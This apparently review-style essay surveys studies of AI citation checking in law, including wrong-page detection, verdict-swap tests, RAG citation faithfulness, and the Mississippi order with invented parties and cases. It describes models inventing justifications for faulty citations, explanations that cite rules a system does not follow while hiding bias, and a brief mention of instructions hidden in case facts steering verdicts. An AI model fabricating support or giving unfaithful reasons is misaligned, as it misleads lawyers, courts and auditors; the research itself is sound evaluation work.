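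Verma treated the original citations as correct and created wrong ones in three ways. Some items cited an unrelated case, and the models caught 93% to 100% of those. Others cited a different case that the same opinion had cited earlier. Those errors are harder to spot because the two cases appear in related legal contexts, and the models caught 74% to 93%. The last group cited the right case but the wrong page, and the models caught 37% to 61% of those errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

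Verma tested fourteen configurations of thirteen models. The newest were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers have since replaced all three. The table shows five of the configurations. The false positive rate is the share of sound citations that the model flagged.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | False positive rate, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False positive rate, briefs |
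|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but it also rejected a third of the correct citations there and half of those in briefs. The figures for wrong pages in briefs are not precise to the decimal place, because only 145 citations in the collection had a page number. The margin of error on GPT-5.4's 82% is at least six percentage points either way.

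In one example, a court had quoted a 1993 decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the citation from page 364, where the words appear, to page 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation with the explanation that the source "explicitly says" something very similar to the quotation. It gave invented reasons of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. A lawyer who read the reason instead of the page would be falsely reassured.

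Most of the wrong-page items included a direct quotation. When GPT-5 missed an error in one of these, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have caught nearly all of those misses, although brackets, omissions and scanning errors would cause some trouble. A well-designed checker would run that search first and use the model for paraphrases.

### Forty citations, four of them wrong

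Suppose a lawyer uses GPT-5.4 with reasoning to check a brief with 40 citations, four of which point to the wrong page. At a recall of 82%, the model catches 0.82 × 4 = 3.3 of the errors. At a false positive rate of 14.4%, it also flags 0.144 × 36 = 5.2 of the correct citations. The lawyer gets eight or nine warnings, about three of which are right, and one wrong citation probably stays in the brief.

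This could still be useful, since the lawyer reads eight or nine sources instead of 40, but it becomes less useful as the brief improves. If only one citation is wrong, the lawyer has a 0.82 chance of catching it and still gets between five and six false alarms. A careful drafter will therefore find most of the warnings useless, and may stop reading them and miss a real error.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt. It told the models to look for any quoted words, to judge the page and not the case as a whole, and not to claim that a page states something unless it does. These are the results for the same imaginary brief:

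| Checker | Errors caught, out of 4 | False alarms, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, standard prompt | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter prompt | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made models more likely to flag any citation but no better at picking out the bad ones. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate on briefs tripled to 36.7%, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which caught almost one more error in every four while raising less than one extra false alarm. With the stricter prompt, Claude caught nearly as many errors as GPT-5.4 did with the standard one, and raised half as many false alarms.

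### When lawyers disagree about support

The scores also depend on Verma's answer key, which assumes that every original citation was sound and every altered one was unsound. Three legal analysts with litigation experience tested that assumption on 23 citations from the opinions and 23 from the briefs. On average they agreed with the key 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, though one analyst agreed on only 69.6% of the citations from briefs. These percentages are rough because there were so few citations, but a model that caught 82% of the wrong pages in briefs may have done nearly as well as the analysts.

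Some of the disagreement probably arises because judgments often make the same point twice, so a page that Verma picked as wrong may support the claim after all. A model that accepts such a citation is right, but the test counts its answer as a miss. The analysts also had the full decision, whereas the models were given only the page.

Citations are even harder to check when lawyers argue by analogy, as they often do. Suppose a lawyer cites paragraph 48 of *Campbell* for the proposition that prison staff may not read a prisoner's emails to a solicitor. The judgment is about letters and does not mention email, so a strict checker would flag the citation as unsupported. Many judges would accept it, because the reason for protecting letters applies equally to emails. Others might first ask whether the prison could screen emails for threats in a way that was impossible with paper. The two sides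 would be arguing about this in court, so a yes-or-no answer from the checker would favour one of them.

American lawyers mark such cases by putting "see" or "cf." before a citation that gives indirect support, and "but see" before one that supports the opposite view. Verma left out citations that serve only as background, comparison or contrast, which made up about 20% of citations in opinions and 27% in briefs. The experiment therefore concentrates on citations offered as direct support, where a yes-or-no answer makes most sense. A tool for real briefs would also have to handle the others.

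In a small test of a related problem, Verma replaced the original authority in each citation with a case which that authority had distinguished or criticised. The models caught 68% to 100% of the swaps. These figures don't support Verma's suggestion that such errors may be even harder to detect than wrong pages. Older models had trouble with sound citations that involved a distinguished case. GPT-4o rejected 74% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected none. Each set had fewer than 40 items, too few to rank the models.

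### The whole opinion in hand

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) report much higher scores on a benchmark called PARCEL. It contains 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. Each claim imitates the note in brackets that American lawyers add after a citation to explain what the case decided. The model reads the full decision and labels the claim as supported, refuted or not found.

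A language model wrote supported claims from the decisions and then introduced errors into them. To create refuted claims, it reversed the outcome, changed a condition, replaced a name, or attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge. To create unsupported claims, it added a precedent the court never cited, a plausible detail such as a filing date, or an argument the court never discussed. A quarter of the claims were supported, half were refuted, and a quarter were unsupported.

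The best of seven models, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, gave the right label 97% of the time. The others, all from 2024 and 2025, scored between 81% and 95%. The researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the real notes they patterned the claims on, which may have given it a small advantage.

Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction. Across all seven models, 15.4% of the claims with no support were accepted as supported, compared with 4.3% of the refuted claims. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, accepted 48.8% of the claims with no support. A reader can show a contradiction by pointing to a sentence, but has to go through the entire decision to establish that something is missing. Added precedents were the hardest to detect, with an average accuracy of 72%. Among the refuted claims, the models did worst on those that confused the majority with the dissent, averaging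 86% accuracy. That confusion would particularly worry lawyers, because a dissent is not binding.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. In one case the court upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law. The claim described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, which is what that section prohibits. Those words do not appear in the decision, so the correct answer in the key is "not found", and most of the models were marked wrong for answering "supported". Demir and Canbaz regard this as a failure because the models relied on outside legal knowledge instead of the text. Relying on such knowledge would be dangerous if the legislature had since amended the statute. But a practising lawyer would probably call the claim a fair description of the case.

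### Why the scores are so different

Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in all three experiments, so one can compare the tests with the model held constant.

| Experiment | What the model received | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | An excerpt and search tools | 66.9% | 83% of its flags |
| Verma, opinions | The cited page (wrong-page errors) | 59.2% | 11.9% of sound citations |
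| Verma, briefs | The cited page (wrong-page errors) | 74.8% | 12.0% of sound citations |
| Demir and Canbaz | The full decision | 90.0% | Almost no sound claims |

Most of the improvement must come from the task being easier. In PARCEL the model always has the right document, so it cannot mistake a gap in CourtListener for an invented case. It has no page number to check, and a claim counts as supported if the court said it anywhere in the decision. The claims are also short and stand alone, whereas a paragraph from a real brief may contain several statements, and the checker has to work out which of them the citation is meant to support. Finally, half of the PARCEL claims contradict the decision outright, and those are the easier kind to catch.

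The 97% score is therefore genuine but covers only the last step of the job. It also suggests that a company with a complete database could build a better checker by having software split a brief into single claims, attach the full text of each cited decision, and ask the model about one claim at a time. The splitting could introduce its own errors, and none of the three experiments tested it on whole briefs.

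### Newer models and second opinions

The most recent results come from models available in October 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* used passages in which a court had cited a case and described its holding in brackets. The test removed the description and asked models to choose from five possible holdings or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, so "none" was the right answer.

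Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 38% of those items, GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81% and GPT-4o mini, from 2024, in 86%. These are small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, and they had to choose without seeing the cited decision. The best systems of late 2026 would surely do better with the full text. But as in PARCEL, many models name an authority when they should answer that there is none.

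The test also covered a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious of these models, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the items where no option was correct, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that contained the correct holding. A firm can set the probability at which such a model raises a warning, and so decide how many needless checks it will accept.

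Two models together did better than one. When the test accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if one of the probability models agreed, the share of items with a wrong citation fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share sent to a person needlessly rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir and Canbaz's results point the same way, since only eight of their 3,396 claims fooled all seven models.

Whether fewer wrong citations are worth more human checks depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless check, and nobody seems to have measured that. A needless check may take a few minutes, while a wrong citation can lead to a fine. When a wrong citation was counted as five times as bad as a needless check, some combination of two models beat either one alone for every pair tested. At ten times, the best policy for most pairs cut wrong citations to about 2% or less but sent more than half of all citations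 to a person.

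## Swapping the cited law to see whether the verdict changes

A citation checker can confirm that a passage supports a claim, but not whether the passage affected the verdict. Testing that requires changing the law, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports this test on seven language models and four collections of legal texts. The models usually named the right authority, but they often gave the same verdict after the researchers replaced that authority with an unrelated one. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. They may well be right, but much of their evidence can be explained more simply by the models' many mistakes.

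### The same facts under two laws

The researchers illustrate the method with an invented case that resembles *Campbell*. In it, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The researchers ask the model whether this breaches Article 8 of the European Convention, then give it the same facts and ask about Article 3, the ban on torture and degrading treatment. A model that applies the two articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. If it finds a violation both times, it may be basing its verdict on the facts without applying the law.

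Each model had instructions to reason step by step, name the legal test, statute, precedent or clause it relied on, and finish with a verdict in a fixed form. Each model usually received 30 cases from a collection. The ranges in the table run from the model that changed its verdict least often to the one that changed it most often.

| Collection | What the researchers replaced | Verdicts that changed |
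|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 with Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court | "Criminal procedure" with "economic activity" | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | A duty to give notice of compelled disclosure with a ban on solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD (US precedents) | The name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% |

By comparison, the models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. This was easy because the instructions required them to name an authority and, in three of the collections, the question already contained the correct one. A model asked about Article 8 could get full marks by repeating the question in its opening sentence, and most models did this.

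The CaseHOLD figures are the weakest evidence, although they look the most damning. Each item is a passage from an American judgment that cites a case, with that case's holding blanked out, and the model picks the missing holding from five options. The researchers changed only the name of the cited case, leaving the rest of the passage and the five options the same. A lawyer would choose the same holding with the name covered up, so the change rate should ideally be zero. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant, and they base their main claim on the other three collections.

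One of those three, the Supreme Court collection, doesn't involve a citation. The model has to say whether an opinion is mainly about criminal procedure, and then whether it is mainly about economic activity. These are subject headings, which no court would cite as authority for a result. The test still shows whether a model answers the question it is asked, but the experiment's evidence about legal authority comes mostly from the human rights cases and the contracts.

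### What a perfect model would have scored

A verdict that stays the same after the swap can be correct. If a prison neither interfered with a man's letters nor ill-treated him, the right answer is "no violation" under both articles. The change rate therefore needs a benchmark, which can be calculated for the contracts. The correct answers to the two questions differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a model that made no mistakes would have changed its verdict 40% of the time. All six models tested on contracts changed theirs more often than that.

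The benchmark for the Supreme Court cases is at least 50%, because half of the opinions concerned criminal procedure and none of those could also count as economic activity. Three of the seven models were well below that, at 30.0%, 33.3% and 43.3%.

Sadhu and colleagues noticed this problem and reran the test on cases where the correct answers differ, so a model that makes no mistakes would change its verdict every time. On the 12 contracts, the change rates rose to between 50.0% and 66.7%. This still looks like a large gap between citing a clause and depending on it, since at least a third of the verdicts did not change.

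But these models also get many questions wrong, and ordinary mistakes produce unchanged verdicts. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and suppose that a mistake on one question makes a mistake on the other neither more nor less likely. The correct answers are yes to one question and no to the other. The model's two verdicts then differ if it gets both questions right, which happens with probability *a*², or if it gets both wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)². If it gets just one right, the verdicts match. So:

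P(verdict changes) = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, answered 76.7% of the contract questions correctly. The formula gives 0.767² + 0.233² = 0.64, so a model with that error rate should change its verdict 64% of the time even if it always reads the clause it is asked about. Gemma changed 67% of its verdicts. The next table compares the expected and actual rates for every model that took the stricter test. The expected rates apply the formula to the accuracy that Sadhu and colleagues report for each model in the main test.

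| Model | Contracts: expected | Contracts: observed | Human rights: expected | Human rights: observed | Supreme Court: expected | Supreme Court: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 67% | 80% | 48% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61% | 67% | 72% | 52% | 61% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 50% | 57% | 53% | 87% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 64% | 50% | 21% | 61% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 67% | 56% | 43% | 72% | 67% |
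| Legal-Δ 14B | 64% | 67% | – | – | – | – |

On the contracts, every model changed its verdict about as often as its error rate predicts. The unchanged verdicts therefore add no evidence that the models ignored the clause beyond the errors themselves, though they don't show careful reading either. Each model had only 10 to 12 usable contracts, so one more changed verdict would move its figure by eight to ten percentage points. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would also change its verdict half the time, close to the score of the least accurate model here. Ignoring the clause can also cause wrong answers, so a model's low accuracy may partly be a result of ignoring it.

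The court cases fit the researchers' conclusion better. All ten observed figures are lower than expected, some by more than 30 points. The reported accuracies cannot hold for these cases. Whenever a verdict stays the same here, the model has got one question right and the other wrong. Llama 3.1 8B changed 52% of its verdicts on the Supreme Court cases, so even if both answers were right whenever the verdict changed, it answered at most 76% of the questions correctly, whereas its reported accuracy was 92.9%. Either the new questions and cases were harder, or the model tended to repeat its earlier answer, which is what Sadhu and colleagues suspect. Telling these explanations apart would require each model's accuracy on both questions for these cases.

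### How much of the change was noise

A model may also change its verdict for no legal reason. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, five models changed their verdicts in 14% to 23% of the human rights cases. Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changed more verdicts for every model, so the cited article had some effect. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed 23% of its verdicts after the rewording and 59% after the swap.

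The researchers also replaced the real article with a placeholder with no legal standing. They treat changes in the verdict as another measure of instability, and are troubled that two models changed their verdicts more often for the placeholder than for Article 3. I am less sure that this is a fault, because a sensible reader would presumably find no violation of a law that does not exist, and so would reverse every earlier finding of a violation.

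The researchers also used each model's internal numbers to estimate, at the end of every sentence of its reasoning, which verdict it was leaning towards. If a model had settled on "violation" before it mentioned Article 8, that would suggest the citation was added afterwards. They found no such case, but the test could hardly have detected one, because the models named the article in their opening sentence and the first estimate came at the end of that sentence. After the verdict had settled, the six models in the main human rights test mentioned the article again in only 20% to 70% of cases. This is also weak evidence about whether they relied on the article, since a person can keep applying a rule without repeating its number.

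The samples were small, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Qwen3 14B, for example, changed 31% of its verdicts on the human rights cases, with an error range of 14% to 48%. The largest model tested was Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024. It changed 77% of its verdicts on the Supreme Court cases, more than any other model, and was also the most accurate on them. On the human rights cases it changed only 40%. Sadhu and colleagues also report that an instruction hidden in the facts of a case could usually determine the verdict, which is a security problem separate from citation.

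### A test closer to what courts do

Asking about Article 3 instead of Article 8 changes the question along with the law. In a real dispute, the question stays the same and the lawyers argue about which rule governs it. A more realistic test would keep asking whether staff breached Article 8 by opening the letter, but alter paragraph 48 of *Campbell* to allow random checks. The model might know the real judgment from training and answer from memory, so an invented statute would work better still. The most useful score would be the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right, because a model that gets both wrong also changes its verdict.

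Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, came closer to this design. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was. This is good evidence that a verdict can depend on the supplied law, though it comes from a single case and a larger model than most of those Sadhu and colleagues used.

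The evidence from other cases is mixed. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models followed legal rules rigidly and largely disregarded what was fair in the circumstances when told to follow the law, but disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Giving them precedents made little difference, which may be because they were already following the rule. The finding therefore does not show that they ignore precedents that conflict with their first answer.

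### Moving a citation with four words

Researchers who study search-based question answering have run the reverse test, keeping the answer fixed and seeing whether they can change the citation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of faithfulness to citations. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

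Their test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. They ask the question again and see whether the model now cites the altered passage.

The original passage usually stays in place, so a model that cites the text it relied on should keep citing the original. Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was a random passage.

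Those percentages lacked a control, because Wallat and colleagues did not report how often the model would have cited the same passages with nothing planted in them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. In one of their examples, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon summary.

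The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for some other statement. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after the planting, but 100% of the time without it, because the researchers had picked them from the model's own citations. The high rate after the planting therefore doesn't show that misattribution was common. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted statement, the effect fell to between 11% and 20%.

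Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to give correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5 with three search agents that other researchers had built from it by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the share of statements for which the citation moved to a relevant, previously uncited passage. In this version of the test, the control rate is zero because removing the planted words restores the original text.

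| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the original model, about one citation in seven moved on two of the Wikipedia sets and one in eleven on the third. Training on correct answers did not help. The only difference large enough to rule out chance was R-Search's three-point increase on the web pages, which was a change for the worse. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more, but it would have missed a small one. It also did not let the agents run their own searches, which they were trained to do. The result makes sense because the reward is the same whether the model cites the article about Ledger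 or the cartoon.

Khan and Bhuyan admit that their main result has a more charitable reading. Once the researchers have added the words, the cartoon summary does say that Heath Ledger plays the Joker, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages provided. On this reading, the test shows that the model's citations depend on wording, but it doesn't show where the model's answers come from.

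Even that would be a concern in law, because the words of a rule may appear in many texts that have no authority. A tool that looks for matching words could cite a dissent or the losing side's argument. But none of these experiments used legal questions, and the rate was much lower on web pages, so the Wikipedia figures may not apply to statutes and judgments.

### How one model decides to add a citation

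van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a simple question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, together with one document. In one run the document contained the answer, and in the other it was irrelevant. Given the relevant document, the model tended to follow its answer with a square bracket, which begins a citation. Given the irrelevant one, it tended to end the sentence with a full stop.

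They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the bracket and the full stop. If copying a component's values from the relevant run restores the preference for the bracket, that component contributes to the decision to cite.

Much of the decision whether to cite came from a fairly shallow match between the document and the question. Early in its processing, the model detects that "Uganda" appears in both. Later components combine this signal with others until the model either starts a citation or ends the sentence. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the citation may come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer, so it doesn't necessarily show where the answer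 came from.

They also showed that these components cause the model to cite. Strengthening them by a fifth restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Weakening a more narrowly chosen group removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. But the study covers one small model, mostly with a single short document, and the researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they cannot say how much answering and citing overlap. If larger models work similarly, a legal research tool might cite a case because it mentions the same statute or company as the question.

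### Judges who decide first

In the worst case, a model reaches its verdict first and looks for an authority afterwards. Some judges have said that they work this way too. Hutcheson was a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench when he described his method in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He decided easy cases more or less by rule of thumb. In hard ones he studied all the material, brooded over it, and waited for a hunch. In one patent case he announced from the bench that he would give his mind a chance to "hunch it out". His hunch was that the device was a true invention, so he wrote an opinion to support it, and both sides accepted the result.

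Hutcheson separates the decision from what he calls the "apologia" for it, the opinion in which the judge explains or excuses the result. His essay is a classic statement of legal realism. If it describes judges accurately, they too cite law to justify decisions they have already made.

The usual answer is that law has never depended on the order in which judges think. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom used the distinction between discovery and justification to explain the realists' quarrel with the formalists, who saw judging as the application of rules. The realists were studying how judges arrive at decisions, including through hunches, and the formalists were studying how published opinions justify them. An appeal court examines the opinion, so the judgment stands if the cited cases exist, bind the court and support the result, even if the judge thought of the result first. On this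 view, an AI system's draft should be assessed the same way, and experiments on what produced it are irrelevant.

Law also matters more in Hutcheson's own account than his talk of hunches suggests. The hunch came only after he had read the briefs and the authorities, so they could have shaped it. He then still had to find a legal category that would plausibly support the result, and he says a judge who cannot find one will feel uncomfortable. Having to justify a decision afterwards can therefore still stop a bad one.

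Experiments with real judges give the realists some support. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-4o. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. The defendant's personal characteristics, though legally irrelevant, had a large effect, and the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned those characteristics.

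Spamann and Klöhn report that only 32 judges took part, that each spent 55 minutes on the case, and that the precedent was deliberately weak. The study therefore provides little evidence about how judges treat a binding decision of their own supreme court. Later experiments supported the finding that precedent had little effect more than the finding that sympathy mattered. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann (2021) reports that precedent again had a barely detectable effect among 299 judges from seven countries. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the applicable law affected their decisions, and no sign that sympathy did.

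The comparison favours human judges less clearly than one might expect, because in the war crimes case it was GPT-4o that followed the precedent.

### Why unfaithful reasons can still do harm

The realist argument shows that a good justification can come after the decision. But people use legal reasons for more than judging whether one result was sound, and the argument does not establish that they can rely on such a justification for those other purposes.

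People use the reasons given for a decision to predict the next result. Dewey (1924), in *Logical Method and Law*, distinguished the logic of searching for a decision from the logic of expounding it, much as later writers separate discovery from justification. He thought the exposition should keep the decision from looking arbitrary and indicate a rule for similar cases in future, so that people know the legal consequences of what they do. He also warned that judges are tempted to replace the reasoning that led them to a conclusion with language that only looks rigorous.

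In a hypothetical prison service, an AI system decides complaints about opened letters. Every decision cites paragraph 48 of *Campbell* and says whether staff had reasonable cause, but the system actually decides by whether a solicitor submitted the complaint. Solicitors mostly submit strong complaints, so this test gives the same result as the cited rule in 95 cases out of 100. An auditor who checks 20 random decisions against the rule has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding nothing wrong. When the prison service introduces an online form, prisoners with strong complaints begin to submit them without a solicitor, and the system starts to reject them. The earlier decisions gave no warning of this because they cited a rule the system was not following.

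Once Hutcheson had published his opinion in the patent case, lawyers could quote it back to him and to other judges. Even if a hunch produced the result, the stated reason became a precedent that later courts had to follow, distinguish or reject. A language model's earlier reasons, by contrast, don't influence its later decisions unless someone puts them into its input. Without that input, Dewey's second purpose fails, because the text contains a rule that nobody, including the system, will be held to. Programs that compute their results from coded precedents avoid this problem because they apply the rule they print.

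Requiring reasons may also discipline people more than it disciplines models. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, count constraining judges among the purposes of written reasons, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues do. In the 50,000 decisions that Katz and Zamir collected the following year, the language models, unlike the human participants, mostly gave the same answer whether or not they had to give reasons. This weakens the analogy between a judge's after-the-fact justification and a model's, because having to write one may still change the judge's mind.

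Eric Posner drew a similar conclusion about machine judges, even though GPT-4o appeared to follow the law more closely than human judges in his own experiment. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he listed the unreliability of models' explanations among the main obstacles to replacing judges. Models produce plausible legal arguments, he said, but it is not clear that the reasons they give are the actual basis for their decisions. They learn from published opinions, which contain the official justifications and leave out whatever else influenced the judges.

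The other harm is that a respectable citation can hide an unlawful ground. The judges in the war crimes experiment did this, presumably without meaning to. Their readers saw a discussion of precedent and could not detect that the defendant's character had influenced the decision. If an AI system favours or disfavours applicants of a certain nationality, its citations may look just as proper, and an appeal court that reads only the text will miss the bias.

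This test is easier to run on an AI system than on a judge. Spamann and Klöhn had to give different versions of the appeal to different judges, because a judge who has decided one version cannot forget it before reading the other. Their finding therefore applies to the group and cannot identify which judges the defendant's character influenced. An AI system can decide the same case once with the applicant's nationality changed and again with the cited precedent reversed, and repeated runs of the unchanged case would show how much of any difference is noise. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for evidence that an AI system's explanations are faithful, even though nobody could obtain such evidence for a judge. The case for requesting this evidence is strongest where officials accept the system's drafts in bulk, and weakest where a judge works through the argument herself and would have reached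 the same result without the system.

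## A United States court order built on false sources

American courts first encountered AI-invented citations in lawyers' filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers gave a federal court in Manhattan a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and they stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool if they made sure their filings were accurate. He also listed several harms, in a passage that the Georgia appeals judge Watkins (2025) later quoted in *Shahid v. Esaam*. One is that someone may defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt its authenticity. That worry is more serious when the false sources are in a court's own order.

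The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it does not systematically track what judges do about suspect filings. The best count comes from a public database of court decisions on AI-hallucinated material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without lawyers, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

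Liu and colleagues had found that such filings increased every year, but Charlotin's figures fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, on pace for about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a tracker that listed 2,203 cases on 19 October. If that is the same database, it gained 131 cases in the next five weeks, more than the 117 it listed for the whole quarter. Some of the additions must then have been older cases that Charlotin found late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

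### The Mississippi restraining order

House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. It stops them from requiring diversity training, for example. An institution that breaks the law twice can lose its state funding. A group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal trial court for southern Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law briefly while the judge considers the case more fully.

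Much of the order was false. The fullest accounts of its errors are Robinson (2026), *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, and Arrington (2026), *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, both based on the later appeal ruling. Wingate named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association. He also named two officials whom the plaintiffs had not sued in those roles. He attributed to the statute four phrases that it does not contain, including "critical race theory". He wrote that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, although the record contained no evidence of this. He also cited declarations (signed statements of evidence) from four people who do not appear in the record and, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist".

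The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. On 23 July the court removed the order from the docket, the public list of documents in a case, and replaced it with a corrected version still dated 20 July. The state asked Wingate to restore the original to the docket as a superseded order. He refused on 1 August, and ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he attributed the problems to "clerical errors".

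Later that month, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which can block a law until the case ends. In this order, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025), he found that House Bill 1193 conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Mississippi Free Press article *Mississippi’s Ban on Diversity Programs in Public Schools Will Remain Blocked* quotes him as calling the challenged parts "unconstitutionally vague".

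Wingate explained the errors only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In a letter to the courts' administrators, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Someone had then mistakenly docketed an early draft that had not gone through his chambers' usual levels of review, which include citation-checking software.

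This explains the first version of the order better than the second. The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The news site *Mississippi Today* had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. Either the corrected order also did not go through the software check, or the check missed an invented case. Wingate does not mention *Cousins* in the letter.

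### What the appeals court objected to

The state appealed. On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to give the case to another judge. The court did not rule on whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

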